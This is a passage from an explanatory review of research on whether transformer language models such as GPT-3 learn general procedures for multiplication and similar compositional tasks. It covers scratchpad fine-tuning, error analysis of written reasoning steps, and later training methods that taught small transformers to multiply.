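When Dziri and colleagues trained the model on answers alone, they used up to 14 passes through the multiplication problems, 12 through the puzzles and four through the number lists. They then kept whichever version did best on the validation problems, which is standard practice. But those problems were the same sizes as the training problems, so this procedure could not identify a version that was slightly better at larger ones.

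### Training on answers alone

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 correctly answered 9% of problems multiplying two three-digit numbers and 28% of those multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number. After fine-tuning, it was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data. Dziri and colleagues had kept the test problems out of the training set, so GPT-3 had not memorized their answers.

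The training did not improve GPT-3's accuracy on problems just outside that range. According to Quanta Magazine, the fine-tuned model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a three-digit number 2% of the time, compared with 4% before fine-tuning, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Dziri told the magazine that models that truly understood the task "should get the implicit algorithm".

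GPT-3's fall from near-perfect accuracy on three-digit products to 2% on four-by-three problems means that it had not learned a method it could apply to the larger size. Error propagation may explain a gradual decline, but not such an abrupt one. Suppose a model knows the school method and gets 99% of three-digit products right. Each of those takes nine one-digit products, and a four-by-three problem takes twelve. If the model slipped at the same rate on each one-digit product, it should still get more than 98% of the larger problems right.

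The length of the answers probably contributed to GPT-3's errors. About five in six products of a four-digit and a three-digit number have seven digits, while no answer in the training data had more than six. But even if all its correct answers were six-digit products, GPT-3 would have got only about 12% of those products right, so length is not the whole explanation.

Dziri and colleagues found the same pattern in the other two tasks. GPT-3 did well on lists of up to five numbers and on puzzles of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on lists of six to ten numbers and on bigger puzzles. With the longer lists, it often returned fewer entries than the question required. It made this mistake with and without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning neither caused nor fixed it.

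### Training on full scratchpads

A model trained only on questions and answers has to infer the method. Dziri and colleagues next fine-tuned GPT-3 on problems with complete scratchpads, which showed the method.

Scratchpad examples are much longer, so training on them costs more. Dziri and colleagues estimated that four passes through all the scratchpad examples would cost $7,440 for three-digit by two-digit multiplication and $74,404 for three-digit by three-digit. This probably explains why the scratchpad training stopped at three digits by two. In another run, they limited the problems by the length of the answer, training on products of up to five digits.

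GPT-3 learned faster from scratchpads than from answers alone, and it again became nearly perfect on problems within the trained range. Dziri and colleagues report that it failed entirely outside that range on all three tasks.

The appendix reports the share of the fine-tuned model's answers that had the right number of digits. These figures suggest that the failure was something other than a simple lack of computing ability. An answer of the wrong length cannot be correct, so this share is an upper limit on accuracy. The table compares it with GPT-3's accuracy before fine-tuning, using figures from Dziri and colleagues for both.

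| Digits in the two numbers | In the scratchpad training? | Exact answers before fine-tuning | Answers of the right length after scratchpad training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | yes | 41% | 100% |
| 3 and 3 | no | 9% | 100% |
| 4 and 1 | no | 85% | 12% |
| 4 and 2 | no | 28% | 54% |
| 4 and 3 | no | 4% | 0% |
| 5 and 1 | no | 76% | 2% |

Before the training, GPT-3 could usually multiply a four-digit number by a single digit. Afterwards it got at most 12% of these problems right, even though each takes only four one-digit products, compared with six for the three-digit by two-digit problems it had mastered.

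The wording of the scratchpads may explain the errors on larger problems. The published sample refers to each digit by its place, as in "the digit in the tens place of 35". If the other scratchpads followed the same wording, training on numbers of up to three digits would never have included a step for the thousands place. A model that had learned to handle the ones, tens and hundreds and then stop would fit every training example but fail on every four-digit number. The errors are consistent with this. On four-by-one problems, the first digit of the answer was always right and the last two were right 96% of the time, as if the model had left out a digit in the middle.

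This supports Dziri and colleagues on an important point, because a model that had learned to repeat the same step for each digit would have applied it to the fourth. But it weakens the idea that GPT-3 failed because the larger problems were too deep or too wide. Some of them required smaller computations than ones it could do, and it could solve many of them before the training.

### Training far past the plateau

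A network's performance on unseen examples sometimes jumps long after it has fitted its training examples. This is called grokking. If GPT-3 was on its way to learning a general method, much longer training might have been enough.

Dziri and colleagues tried prolonged training only on multiplication, because of the cost. They trained GPT-3 on answers alone for 420,000 steps, each an adjustment of the model's parameters after a batch of examples. This run made 60 passes through the data and cost $50,000. A separate run with scratchpads lasted 30,000 steps, or 40 passes, and cost $40,000. Both runs continued far beyond the point where accuracy inside the trained range stopped rising, and neither improved accuracy on larger problems.

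Dziri and colleagues suspected that multiplication was too hard for the model to form the well-organized internal representation that earlier researchers had linked to grokking. They argued that even if still longer training worked, it would be too inefficient to be practical.

The result is less surprising because Dziri and colleagues were hoping for a different improvement from the one seen in the best-known examples of grokking. In those examples, a network memorizes its training examples and much later begins to solve unseen problems of the same kind. GPT-3 could already solve unseen problems of the sizes it was trained on. The hope was that it would begin to solve larger ones, but its training errors were already close to zero, so more training was unlikely to change it much.

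In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that grokking can depend heavily on which examples are in the training data. They removed some of the training examples for modular addition, in which totals wrap around as hours do on a clock. Accuracy on unseen problems rose late in training but stayed well below accuracy on the training examples.

### One token per digit

Another possible cause was the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens. A token can contain several digits, so the columns of the school method do not always line up with the tokens. To test this, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI model, from scratch, with every digit and mathematical symbol as its own token. The training data contained about 90 million examples, covering problems of up to four digits by four. Accuracy was still low, and the model failed on three-digit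 products.

GPT-2 XL failed to learn the task even at sizes it was trained on, since three-digit products were well inside its training range. GPT-3 had mastered those sizes, so the GPT-2 XL run shows a different problem from GPT-3's poor generalization, although Dziri and colleagues present it as a check on that result. The mix of examples may have contributed to the failure, since 89% of all pairs up to four digits by four are four-by-four problems and fewer than 1% are three-by-three. The paper describes the run in a few sentences and gives no accuracy figures.

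The experiment shows that giving each digit its own token is not enough to make multiplication easy to learn. It leaves open whether single-digit tokens would have helped GPT-3 with larger problems, because GPT-2 XL did not learn the smaller ones well enough to test this.

### "Cannot learn" or "did not learn this way"

Dziri and colleagues draw conclusions of varying strength from these failures. In the abstract, they write that models solve such tasks "without necessarily developing systematic problem-solving skills", and in the introduction that transformers "could be inherently limited". They make stronger claims elsewhere. In the appendix, they conclude from the scratchpad runs that the model "cannot learn the underlying computational rules". In the main text, they attribute the failures to the way transformers produce text one token after another, which they call a fundamental challenge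 that step-by-step instruction cannot resolve.

The experiments show only that one model, trained with these examples and scratchpads, did not learn a method that carried over to larger problems. Showing that no such method could be learned would require ruling out other scratchpads, other mixtures of examples and other network designs. Dziri and colleagues tried different scratchpad wordings for multiplication, but all of them described the method taught in school.

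Dziri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that other ways of writing out the steps might work better, and they say that their budget and limited access to the largest models kept them from testing more data and longer training. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in December 2023, Dziri again invited groups with more resources to go further. The researchers also had no access to GPT-3's internal activity, so they could not see which earlier tokens the model was using when it wrote each step.

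The budget limited the training data. Dziri and colleagues calculated that covering every problem up to five digits by five would take about 9.1 billion examples, costing $12 million for answers alone and $700 million with scratchpads. The $700 million figure implies about 1,000 tokens per example. At the 250 tokens they give as typical, the cost would be closer to $180 million, still far more than a research group can spend. Even training on all these problems would have left six-digit numbers outside the trained range, as the next test.

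Within months, *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) challenged the paper by Dziri and colleagues more directly. Zhou and colleagues read that paper as claiming that transformers fundamentally cannot acquire systematic problem-solving abilities, and they set out to find tasks on which transformers can. One was counting from one number to another. A small transformer trained from scratch on sequences of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect on sequences of 100.

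This rules out the general claim that transformers can never carry a procedure over to longer problems. It does not show that GPT-3 could have learned to multiply, because counting is much easier than multiplication. Zhou and colleagues proposed that transformers tend to carry a procedure over when a short program, made only of operations they can easily perform, solves the task at every length. The training examples must also be varied enough that no shorter program fits them all but fails on longer problems.

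GPT-3's scratchpad training appears not to have met the second condition, because "do the ones, tens and hundreds, then stop" fits every example with numbers of up to three digits. The first condition is a problem too, because a method that suits a person with pencil and paper may not suit a transformer. Zhou and colleagues found that a badly chosen scratchpad could make a task harder to learn, and that changing the format of the questions and scratchpads helped models that had learned addition on shorter numbers to add longer ones.

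Other researchers also found that scratchpad format strongly affects how well models handle longer problems. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), training on sums of up to 10 digits carried over to 18 or 20 digits with one format, and training on up to four digits carried over to 26 with another. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) examined scratchpad formats together with positional encoding, the way a network represents each token's position in the text. Dziri and colleagues could not change the positional encoding in GPT-3 because it is a closed model. Later researchers who could change it got small transformers to multiply numbers longer than any in training, as *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) reports.

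None of this refutes the matching hypothesis as an account of what GPT-3 did learn, and Hu and colleagues found support for it without using larger problems. They fine-tuned models, mainly GPT-2, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they chose the test problems at random, the models got all of them right. They then removed a block of 441 neighbouring problems, centred on 50 + 50, from the roughly 10,000 available for training and trained again. Accuracy dropped sharply inside the block, although the missing sums were no longer than the others and the models still had over 95% of the problems to learn from.

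A model that had learned to add should be able to solve 50 + 50 without having seen similar sums in training. Hu and colleagues found that models also depended on similar examples in four other mathematical tasks, and that scratchpads did not remove this dependence. But when they trained models to recite explicit rules for addition and follow them step by step, models trained on sums of up to five digits solved 12-digit sums with more than 95% accuracy.

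## What the models' written steps reveal about right and wrong answers

Dziri and colleagues examined the models' answers in detail because accuracy scores alone can't show whether a model recalled pieces of familiar computations or followed a general procedure but made a mistake. They checked which digits of a product the models got right, how often pieces of the models' written working appeared in the training data, and what kinds of mistakes the working contained. Their claim that models rely on pattern matching is based largely on these checks.

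The models date from early 2023, but the reasoning from evidence to conclusion still matters, because researchers make similar arguments about newer ones.

### Digits that a model can guess from a few inputs

Part of a product can be right even if nobody has done the whole multiplication. The last digit of 35,874 × 62,193 is 2, because 4 × 3 = 12, and the other eight digits make no difference to it. Dziri and colleagues used a measure called **relative information gain** to predict which parts of an answer are open to shortcuts like this. It is the share of the uncertainty about one part of the answer, Y, that goes away when one knows some of the inputs, X:

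relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If Y takes each value y with probability p(y), then H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The gain ranges from 0, if X doesn't help predict Y, to 1, if X completely determines Y.

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers multiplied, which can form 100 pairs. Of these pairs, 27 give a product ending in 0 and nine give one ending in 5. The endings 2, 4, 6 and 8 come from 12 pairs each, and the endings 1, 3, 7 and 9 come from four pairs each. The entropy of this distribution is 3.034 bits, a little less than the 3.322 bits for ten equally likely digits.

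Now suppose that one of the two final digits is known. What remains uncertain depends on which digit it is:

- If it is 0, the product must end in 0, so no uncertainty remains.
- If it is 5, the product ends in 0 or 5 equally often, which leaves 1 bit.
- If it is 2, 4, 6 or 8, the five even endings are equally likely, which leaves 2.322 bits.
- If it is 1, 3, 7 or 9, all ten endings are equally likely, which leaves 3.322 bits.

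The remaining uncertainty averages 2.358 bits over the ten digits, so the gain is (3.034 − 2.358) / 3.034, or about 0.223. Knowing both final digits leaves no uncertainty, so the gain is 1. These values are the same however long the two numbers are.

Dziri and colleagues calculated the gain for other digits too. For two five-digit numbers, the main results were these:

| Known digits | Digit of the product | Relative information gain |
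|---|---|---|
| Last digit of one number | Last | 0.223 |
| Last digits of both | Last | 1.000 |
| First digit of one number | First | 0.199 |
| First digits of both | First | 0.793 |
| First digits of both | Second | 0.088 |
| Last digits of both | Second to last | 0.101 |

For digits further inside the product, no single input digit or pair of digits had a gain above 0.01. A model that relies on simple links between inputs and outputs should therefore do well at the two ends of the product and badly in the middle.

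Dziri and colleagues write the product of two n-digit numbers with 2n digits, putting a zero in front if the product is one digit short. The first digit therefore partly depends on the product's length. The leading digits of the two numbers usually give some indication of that length but don't determine it. For example, 316 × 316 is 99,856, which has five digits, while 317 × 317 is 100,489, which has six, even though all four numbers being multiplied begin with 3.

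As predicted, the models' answers often had the right first and last digits, the right number of trailing zeros and the right order of magnitude, even at problem sizes where hardly any answers were fully correct. This was true with and without scratchpads. For example, when the fine-tuned GPT-3 multiplied a four-digit number by a one-digit number, most of its answers were wrong, but nearly all had the right first and last digits.

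The same measure worked for choosing non-adjacent numbers, where the answer is a list saying which numbers to select. In a list of ten, knowing the first number gives a gain of 0.69 for the first entry of the answer, and knowing the last gives 0.61 for the last entry. The gains for the entries in between range from 0.44 to 0.52. Numbers at the ends have only one neighbour, so there is less to weigh against them. GPT-4's accuracy on the first and last entries was consistently among its highest. GPT-3 was most accurate on the first entry, but Dziri and colleagues could not check the last because its lists were so often too short.

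*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports a similar pattern, with accuracy high for the digits at both ends of a product and low for those in the middle. With more training, accuracy on the middle digits rose to match the rest. The paper also tests more directly how well shortcuts work, by replacing all but a few input digits with zeros and counting how often the product still has the right digit in a given place. For example, keeping only the last digit of each factor always gives the right last digit of the product. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) uses a related measure to track the order in which models learn digits. It found that they learned 50-digit by one-digit products from both ends at once.

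### Why correct outer digits prove little

A person who knew the school method perfectly but slipped now and then would produce much the same pattern, which weakens this evidence. The last digit takes a single one-digit product and no carry, so there is little to get wrong. A slip in one of the lower columns seldom changes the first digit, because its effect has to carry all the way to the front. The middle digits depend on the most partial products and carries, so they are the most likely to be wrong.

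Problems in which the shortcut and the full method give different answers would better show which one a model uses. A model that used only the leading digits could only guess whether a product like 316 × 316 has five digits or six, while a model that carried out the multiplication would get such problems right about as often as any others. Average accuracy on the first digit mixes these problems with the many in which a rough estimate is enough.

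In a November 2023 summary for the Allen Institute for AI, Dziri notes that people use shortcuts too, and sees nothing wrong with learning them. But in Dziri's view, people can tell when a shortcut is appropriate, while language models seem unable to.

Relative information gain also failed to predict some models' errors. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) tested two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B, all open models released in 2023. Each prompt contained two solved multiplications, and the models had to answer without written steps. The researchers ran each model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and measured its confidence in the correct digit.

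When multiplying two five-digit numbers, the larger Llama 2 model had an average confidence of 0.86 in the correct first digit but only 0.13 in the correct last digit. Mistral's figures were 0.99 and 0.22. Relative information gain would suggest the reverse, since two input digits fully determine the last digit but only partly determine the first. So the measure can identify a shortcut in the data that a model may not have learned.

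Gambardella and colleagues then gave the models every correct digit except the last. Confidence in the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43 for Llama 2 and from 0.22 to 0.55 for Mistral, although calculating that digit does not require the earlier ones. The researchers suggest that a model's internal state differs after a wrong digit, and that this makes further wrong digits more likely.

A simpler explanation may be that the Llama models lost track of how many digits the answer needed. When they multiplied 592 by 392, which gives 232,064, their most common output in place of the final 4 was a marker ending the number. Correct earlier digits would make it easier to judge how many digits remained. Each average covers only ten problems, so the exact figures are less reliable than the gap between first and last digits, which appeared in all three models.

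### Looking up the working in the training data

The matching hypothesis also predicts that a model will succeed when its training data contained the pieces of the computation it needs. Dziri and colleagues tested this for multiplication and the number lists. They converted the steps a model had written back into a computation graph, then searched the training examples for pieces of that graph.

Dziri and colleagues call each piece the **full computation** of a node. It consists of the node, everything the node depends on directly or indirectly, and the arrows between them. In the graph of 7 × 49, the full computation of 28 contains only the nodes 7, 4 and 28. The full computation of 34 also contains 9, the product 63 and the carried 6. The full computation of the final answer, 343, is the whole graph.

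A piece counts as seen in training if the graph of some training problem contains an identical piece, even if the two problems differ. For example, multiplying 349 by 27 includes multiplying 349 by 7, which begins with the same 63, carried 6 and 34 as 7 × 49. A model trained on 349 × 27 would have seen the full computation of 34 in 7 × 49, but not that of 343.

Dziri and colleagues then averaged how often the pieces occurred in the training data, separately for right and wrong final answers and for each depth. In both tasks, pieces from correctly solved problems occurred significantly more often. The difference disappeared for the deepest pieces, where both frequencies fell towards zero because the deepest piece is the entire problem and the researchers had kept the test problems out of the training data.

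They took this strong correlation as a sign that matching, rather than general reasoning, may explain the correct answers. But their definition of the measure creates a difference between right and wrong answers whatever the model is doing.

Suppose a model working on 7 × 49 writes 7 × 9 = 56. The training graphs come from a program that multiplies correctly, so this step never appears in them and its frequency is zero. Every later value that depends on the 56 also has a frequency of zero, because its full computation includes the mistake. Correct working contains fewer pieces with zero frequency. A model that had learned the general method but made occasional random slips would therefore show the same kind of gap, even if familiarity had no effect on its accuracy.

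How much this matters depends on which graph the researchers looked up. Their formal definition uses the graph the model generated, which has the problem just described. But their introduction to the analysis refers to the computations needed to solve a problem, which suggests the correct graph. Using the correct graph for every test problem would remove this flaw, because a model's mistakes could not lower the frequency.

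Even then, a difference could come from how hard the problems are. Large multiplications contain long computations that few training examples share, and they give the model more chances to make a mistake. Comparing pieces of the same depth reduces this effect but does not remove it, since a shallow piece can belong to a large multiplication. A stronger test would compare steps of the same kind, all with correct inputs, and check whether the model gets the familiar ones right more often.

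### A definition of matching that makes predictions

Another difficulty is that "matching" can mean many things. Gallagher, who finds the idea helpful, asks what kind of approximate matching is meant and notes that much of the literature uses the word "systematic" without defining it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, also object that researchers usually diagnose pattern matching after the fact. They propose a definition that lets researchers predict from the training data alone which new problems matching can solve.

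Their definition concerns input fragments that a model could swap for each other. Suppose that whenever the training data shows the fragments AB and CD followed by the same third symbol, both give the same output. A model could then treat them as interchangeable. If the training data also includes the output for ABE, the model can give the same output for CDE, even if CDE is not in the data. The **coverage** of a training set is the set of all problems that can be reached from a training example through such swaps.

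Chang and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 50 symbols. One random table maps the first two input symbols to a hidden intermediate value, and another maps that value and the third symbol to the output. Because the tables are random, there is no arithmetic rule to discover, so swapping is the main way to solve new problems. They trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on 10,000 examples.

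Accuracy depended strongly on how many shared contexts supported a swap. The model learned well-supported problems quickly, but its accuracy on poorly supported ones improved only late in very long training. Its accuracy on problems outside the coverage stayed at chance, one in 50, however long it was trained.

This is better evidence that familiarity affects accuracy, because the measure of support comes from the training data and does not depend on the model's mistakes. It also explains how a model can fail on a new combination of steps that it has seen separately if the data contains too little evidence that two fragments lead to the same result.

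The task allows this control but, unlike multiplication, has no general rule to find. Chang and colleagues therefore show what a model can achieve by matching when little else is available, but not that GPT-3 multiplied this way. Hu and colleagues removed sums near 50 + 50 from training, and their models then failed on those sums. Their experiment is a closer comparison to multiplication because addition also has a rule that the models could have learned.

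### Four ways to classify a step

Dziri and colleagues' remaining analysis looks at where the written working goes wrong. It compares each value in the model's graph with the correct value, and also checks whether the value follows from the numbers the model used. A step can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Dziri and colleagues distinguish four classes, which the multiplication 7 × 49 can illustrate:

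| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | The value and calculation are right, as is everything they depend on | 7 × 4 = 28 |
| Local error | The inputs are right but the calculation is wrong | 7 × 9 = 56 |
| Propagation error | The calculation is right but at least one input is wrong | 28 + 5 = 33, after carrying 5 from 56 |
| Restoration error | The value is right although the calculation is wrong | 28 + 5 = 34, after the same wrong carry |

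The term "restoration error" is slightly confusing, since the value is correct and the error is in how the model reached it. A correct solution would have 34 at that point, but the model got 34 from 28 + 5, which is 33.

These classes do not cover every case. If the model carries 5 by mistake and then writes 28 + 5 = 35, the input, calculation and value are all wrong, and none of the definitions applies. A propagation error can also have the right value. In the number-list task, many steps take the largest of several numbers, so a wrong input does not change the result if another number is larger.

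Dziri and colleagues applied the classification to GPT-4 with scratchpad examples in the prompt and to GPT-3 fine-tuned on scratchpads. Nearly every node in the first layers of the graph was fully correct, but the share fell sharply towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors were usually more common than local errors, so many of the wrong values came from correct calculations on wrong inputs. The researchers concluded from this that the models could do single steps, perhaps because they had memorized them, but could not combine them into a correct solution.

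The figures are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem, because one local error can cause many propagation errors. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 56 and makes no further mistakes, its working contains one local error and four propagation errors: the last digit, the carry, the sum and the final answer. In a longer multiplication, the same error would affect more values.

The share of fully correct nodes falls for a similar reason. A node in a late layer depends on many earlier ones, and a single mistake among them disqualifies it. Both results fit the error propagation hypothesis well, and Dziri and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for it. But we can't tell from these results whether the model was recalling each step or calculating it with a general rule.

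### Right answers from wrong steps

Restoration errors are more relevant to matching, because a right value that follows a wrong calculation must have come from something other than that calculation. Dziri and colleagues found many of these errors in the logic puzzles and number lists, and took them as a sign of memorization.

Luck could account for some restoration errors. Each entry in the answer to a number-list problem is either 1 or 2, and a cell in a three-house puzzle has only three candidates, so a model can easily reach the right value by chance after an earlier mistake. This is much less likely in multiplication, where a value may have several digits, and restoration errors were indeed close to zero in some settings.

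When the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size they had not seen in training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the pre-training data contained many multiplication questions with their answers but few with intermediate steps, so the models could output a memorized answer that their working did not support.

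The 82.3% figure covers only correct answers, and it does not mean that 82.3% of the working contained an error. The number of correct answers it is based on is unclear and may be small, because the model trained on scratchpads rarely solved problems outside its trained range.

An error in the written steps could also leave the answer unaffected. Dziri and colleagues treat any node that does not appear in the correct graph as having a wrong value. The scratchpad training probably never included a step for the thousands place, so the steps for a four-digit number could include an extra or misplaced one that counts as an error but doesn't change the result. Two mistakes can also cancel each other out.

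Still, harmless mistakes are unlikely to explain all of these cases. GPT-3 had solved 28% of four-by-two-digit problems before fine-tuning, without a scratchpad, so it could reach some answers directly, perhaps by recall, estimation, a partial method or a mixture of these. Gallagher concludes that the models often ignored the decomposition in the scratchpad and solved parts of the problem more superficially. The 82.3% figure is decent evidence that the written steps did not always determine the answer, but weaker evidence that the model had memorized it.

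Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could establish only a correlation between what a model wrote and the text before it. To find out whether a step affects the answer, one has to change the step and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, did this with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on multiplication problems with the school method written out, using up to 90,000 examples for each combination of lengths. The model then solved new problems of the same sizes almost perfectly. When they trained it on answers alone, it began to struggle on three-digit by three-digit problems and failed completely on larger ones.

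Removing words such as "carry" and "digit" from the written steps, leaving only numbers and symbols, made little difference to accuracy. This suggested that the steps help mainly by storing intermediate values. Zhu and colleagues compare them to variables in a computer program, which hold a value until a later instruction uses it.

To test that comparison, they had the fine-tuned model multiply pairs of four-digit numbers and then changed one number in its working. They deleted everything after the altered number and had the model continue from there. A program calculated what the answer would be if every later step used the new value. The intervention counted as successful if the model gave that answer, which was no longer the correct product.

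In one example, the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. The first step, 3 × 7 = 21, gives a carry of 2, which the researchers changed to 4. The next step then becomes 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, and the model accordingly answered 59,471 instead of 59,451.

Of 9,999 such interventions, 7,383 (74%) succeeded. In these cases, the written values clearly affected the answer. But some interventions changed a number that the model only had to copy, such as the product in the line giving the final result, so the 74% does not measure how often the model calculated correctly with altered values.

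The 2,616 failures had several causes. In 767 cases the model added the partial products wrongly, and in 496 it wrote a partial product that did not match the digits it had just worked out. In the largest group, 1,291 cases, the model made what Zhu and colleagues call shortcut errors, usually when one of the numbers in a step was 0 or 1. For example, while multiplying 7,967 by 1,000, the model used an altered carry to work out the next digit but still gave the unaltered result, 7,967,000. It had apparently copied the number and added zeros without using the digits in its working.

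These shortcuts resemble Dziri and colleagues' restoration errors. In both, the working contains a wrong value but a later line is correct. Here the model need not have memorized the product, because copying a number when multiplying by 1 is a valid general rule. So a correct value after an incorrect step can come from a legitimate shortcut as well as from recall.

The successful interventions also count against a strict version of subgraph matching. Once the researchers had replaced the carry from 3 × 7 with 4, the full computation of every value that depended on it contained a mistake that appears in no correct training example. If the model needed to have seen the full computation before, it should have failed at that point. It usually continued correctly, which means it was responding to the values it needed for the next step.

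A looser version of the hypothesis, that the model recalls each small step separately, is still possible. The altered step 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 occurs in ordinary problems such as 96 × 7, so the model could have seen it during fine-tuning. This explanation works less well for 7,967 × 1,000, where the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. In the school method, no one-digit multiplication produces a carry above 8, so the fine-tuning examples cannot have contained that step, yet the next digit changed as it should. The model may have recalled the one-digit product and the addition separately, but it had to combine them in a way it had never seen in its multiplication training.

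## Training methods that teach small transformers to multiply

The GPT-3 experiments left open whether transformers cannot learn a general method of multiplication or whether ordinary training rarely produces one. Experiments with other transformers and training methods can help settle this, because one network that learns the task is enough to show that the architecture allows it.

In late 2023, researchers began to report small transformers that had learned to multiply. Most are versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, and some multiply numbers of nine or more digits without writing out any intermediate steps. Few of the researchers tested whether the networks could also multiply numbers longer than any they were trained on.

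### Removing the written steps

In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could learn from written steps during training and then answer without writing them in the test. In this approach, which they called implicit chain of thought, the model must compute the intermediate values in its layers and write only the answer.

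Their method, implicit chain of thought, used three networks. A teacher learned to write out the partial products and sums. A student learned to produce the answer from some of the teacher's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. An emulator learned to predict those hidden states from the question alone, so that it and the student could produce the answer without the teacher. GPT-2 Medium multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 2% of the time when trained on answers alone, and 96% of the time with implicit chain of thought.

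Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced a simpler method that uses one network in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They first train a model to write all the steps and the answer. As training continues, they gradually delete the steps from the training examples, starting at the beginning, until only the questions and answers remain. Yejin Choi also co-wrote the 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues.

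For 12 × 34, the steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The training examples give every number with its last digit first, so 48 becomes 8 4, 360 becomes 0 6 3 and the answer becomes 8 0 4. The question itself reads 2 1 × 4 3, and the model has to continue it as follows:

| Stage | Steps to write | Answer to write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
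| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

Once the 8 is removed, the model can no longer read it, so it has to compute internally whatever depends on it. In the experiments, the researchers removed eight tokens in each epoch, or pass through the training data. The steps for multiplying two nine-digit numbers take 246 tokens, so removing them all took about 31 epochs.

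Deng, Choi and Shieber used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters. Its accuracy depended heavily on the training:

| Digits in each number | Trained on answers alone | Writes all the steps | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 100% | 99% |

The model trained only on answers and the model trained with steps that were gradually removed have the same architecture, and both must answer without writing out any steps. The difference in training therefore explains why the first scored 0% on nine-digit numbers and the second scored 99%. The second model cannot have memorized the answers, because each number length had 808,000 training examples, and for nine-digit numbers that is about one in a trillion of the possible pairs.

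This refutes the claim that no transformer can learn to multiply large numbers. But training on questions and answers alone failed here too, which supports a more modest reading of the 2023 results.

Even with the steps available, training often went wrong. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random starting conditions, yet one solved the task and the other failed. On seven-digit numbers, removing 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight left the model unable to recover. Removing steps from the end also worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. The researchers suspect this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones and the model has few positions in the text at which to compute them.

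GPT-2 Small could not learn to multiply 11-digit numbers without writing out some of the steps. When it wrote out only some, it got over 70% of the answers right and was about four times as fast as when it wrote out every step.

The method also helped less outside arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, it raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a larger model, from 38% to 51%, compared with 68% when the model wrote out its steps. Word problems vary more than multiplication problems, and no single procedure solves them all.

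### Digit order, digit positions and easy examples

The training examples for 12 × 34 put the last digit first so that the model can use the digits it has already written to work out the next one. A model that starts with the first digit has to do most of the calculation before it writes anything.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, measured how digit order affects accuracy on products of five-digit numbers. A four-layer transformer got 7.5% right when it wrote the digits in the usual order and 97.4% when it wrote them in reverse. Adding layers helped with the usual order, but a 12-layer transformer still got only 79.1% right.

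The model also has to pair the right digits. Each column of the product is a sum of products of digits whose positions, counted from the right, add up to the same number. For the tens column, for example, we multiply the ones digit of each number by the tens digit of the other, then add the results and any carry. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, a theoretical paper from 2024, therefore argues that a model needs accurate information about digit positions to multiply correctly. Ordinary notation makes these positions harder to determine, because a number's first digit may stand for tens, thousands or millions depending on how many digits follow.

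Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, fixed this by adding zeros at the front until all numbers had the same length, so that 73866 × 1001 became 73866 × 01001. Each place in the text then always stands for the same power of ten. They trained a network of GPT-2 Small's size from scratch on 300,000 examples of up to five digits by five. These are its scores on products of two five-digit numbers:

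| | Usual digit order | Last digit first |
|---|---|---|
| No added zeros | 1% | 2% |
| Added zeros | 59% | 100% |

Without the zeros, reversing the digits made little difference at this size, although it raised accuracy on four-digit by three-digit products from about a third to 97%. The two changes together made the network nearly perfect. The training data covered less than 0.0002% of all pairs of five-digit numbers, so the network must have learned something that applied far beyond its examples.

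Shen and colleagues used both changes and a longer format to train a network that multiplied without written steps. It was essentially perfect on pairs of numbers with up to 12 digits each and got 84% right on pairs of 15-digit numbers. When they raised the maximum to 20 digits, their results for larger numbers were poor.

Adding easy problems to the training data also helps. Qiu and colleagues found that a network trained only on hard products did not even learn to multiply by a single digit. They added problems in which the second number had at most one nonzero digit, such as 57257 × 00002. This raised accuracy from 8.7% to 99.9% in a network that had several layers and wrote the last digit first. The 97.4% for four layers probably comes from training that also included these easy problems. Adding too many lowered accuracy again because it left too few hard problems in the training data.

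Qiu and colleagues mixed the easy and hard problems together. Researchers can also present them in order of difficulty, called a curriculum, which has let models solve problems longer than any they were given correct answers for.

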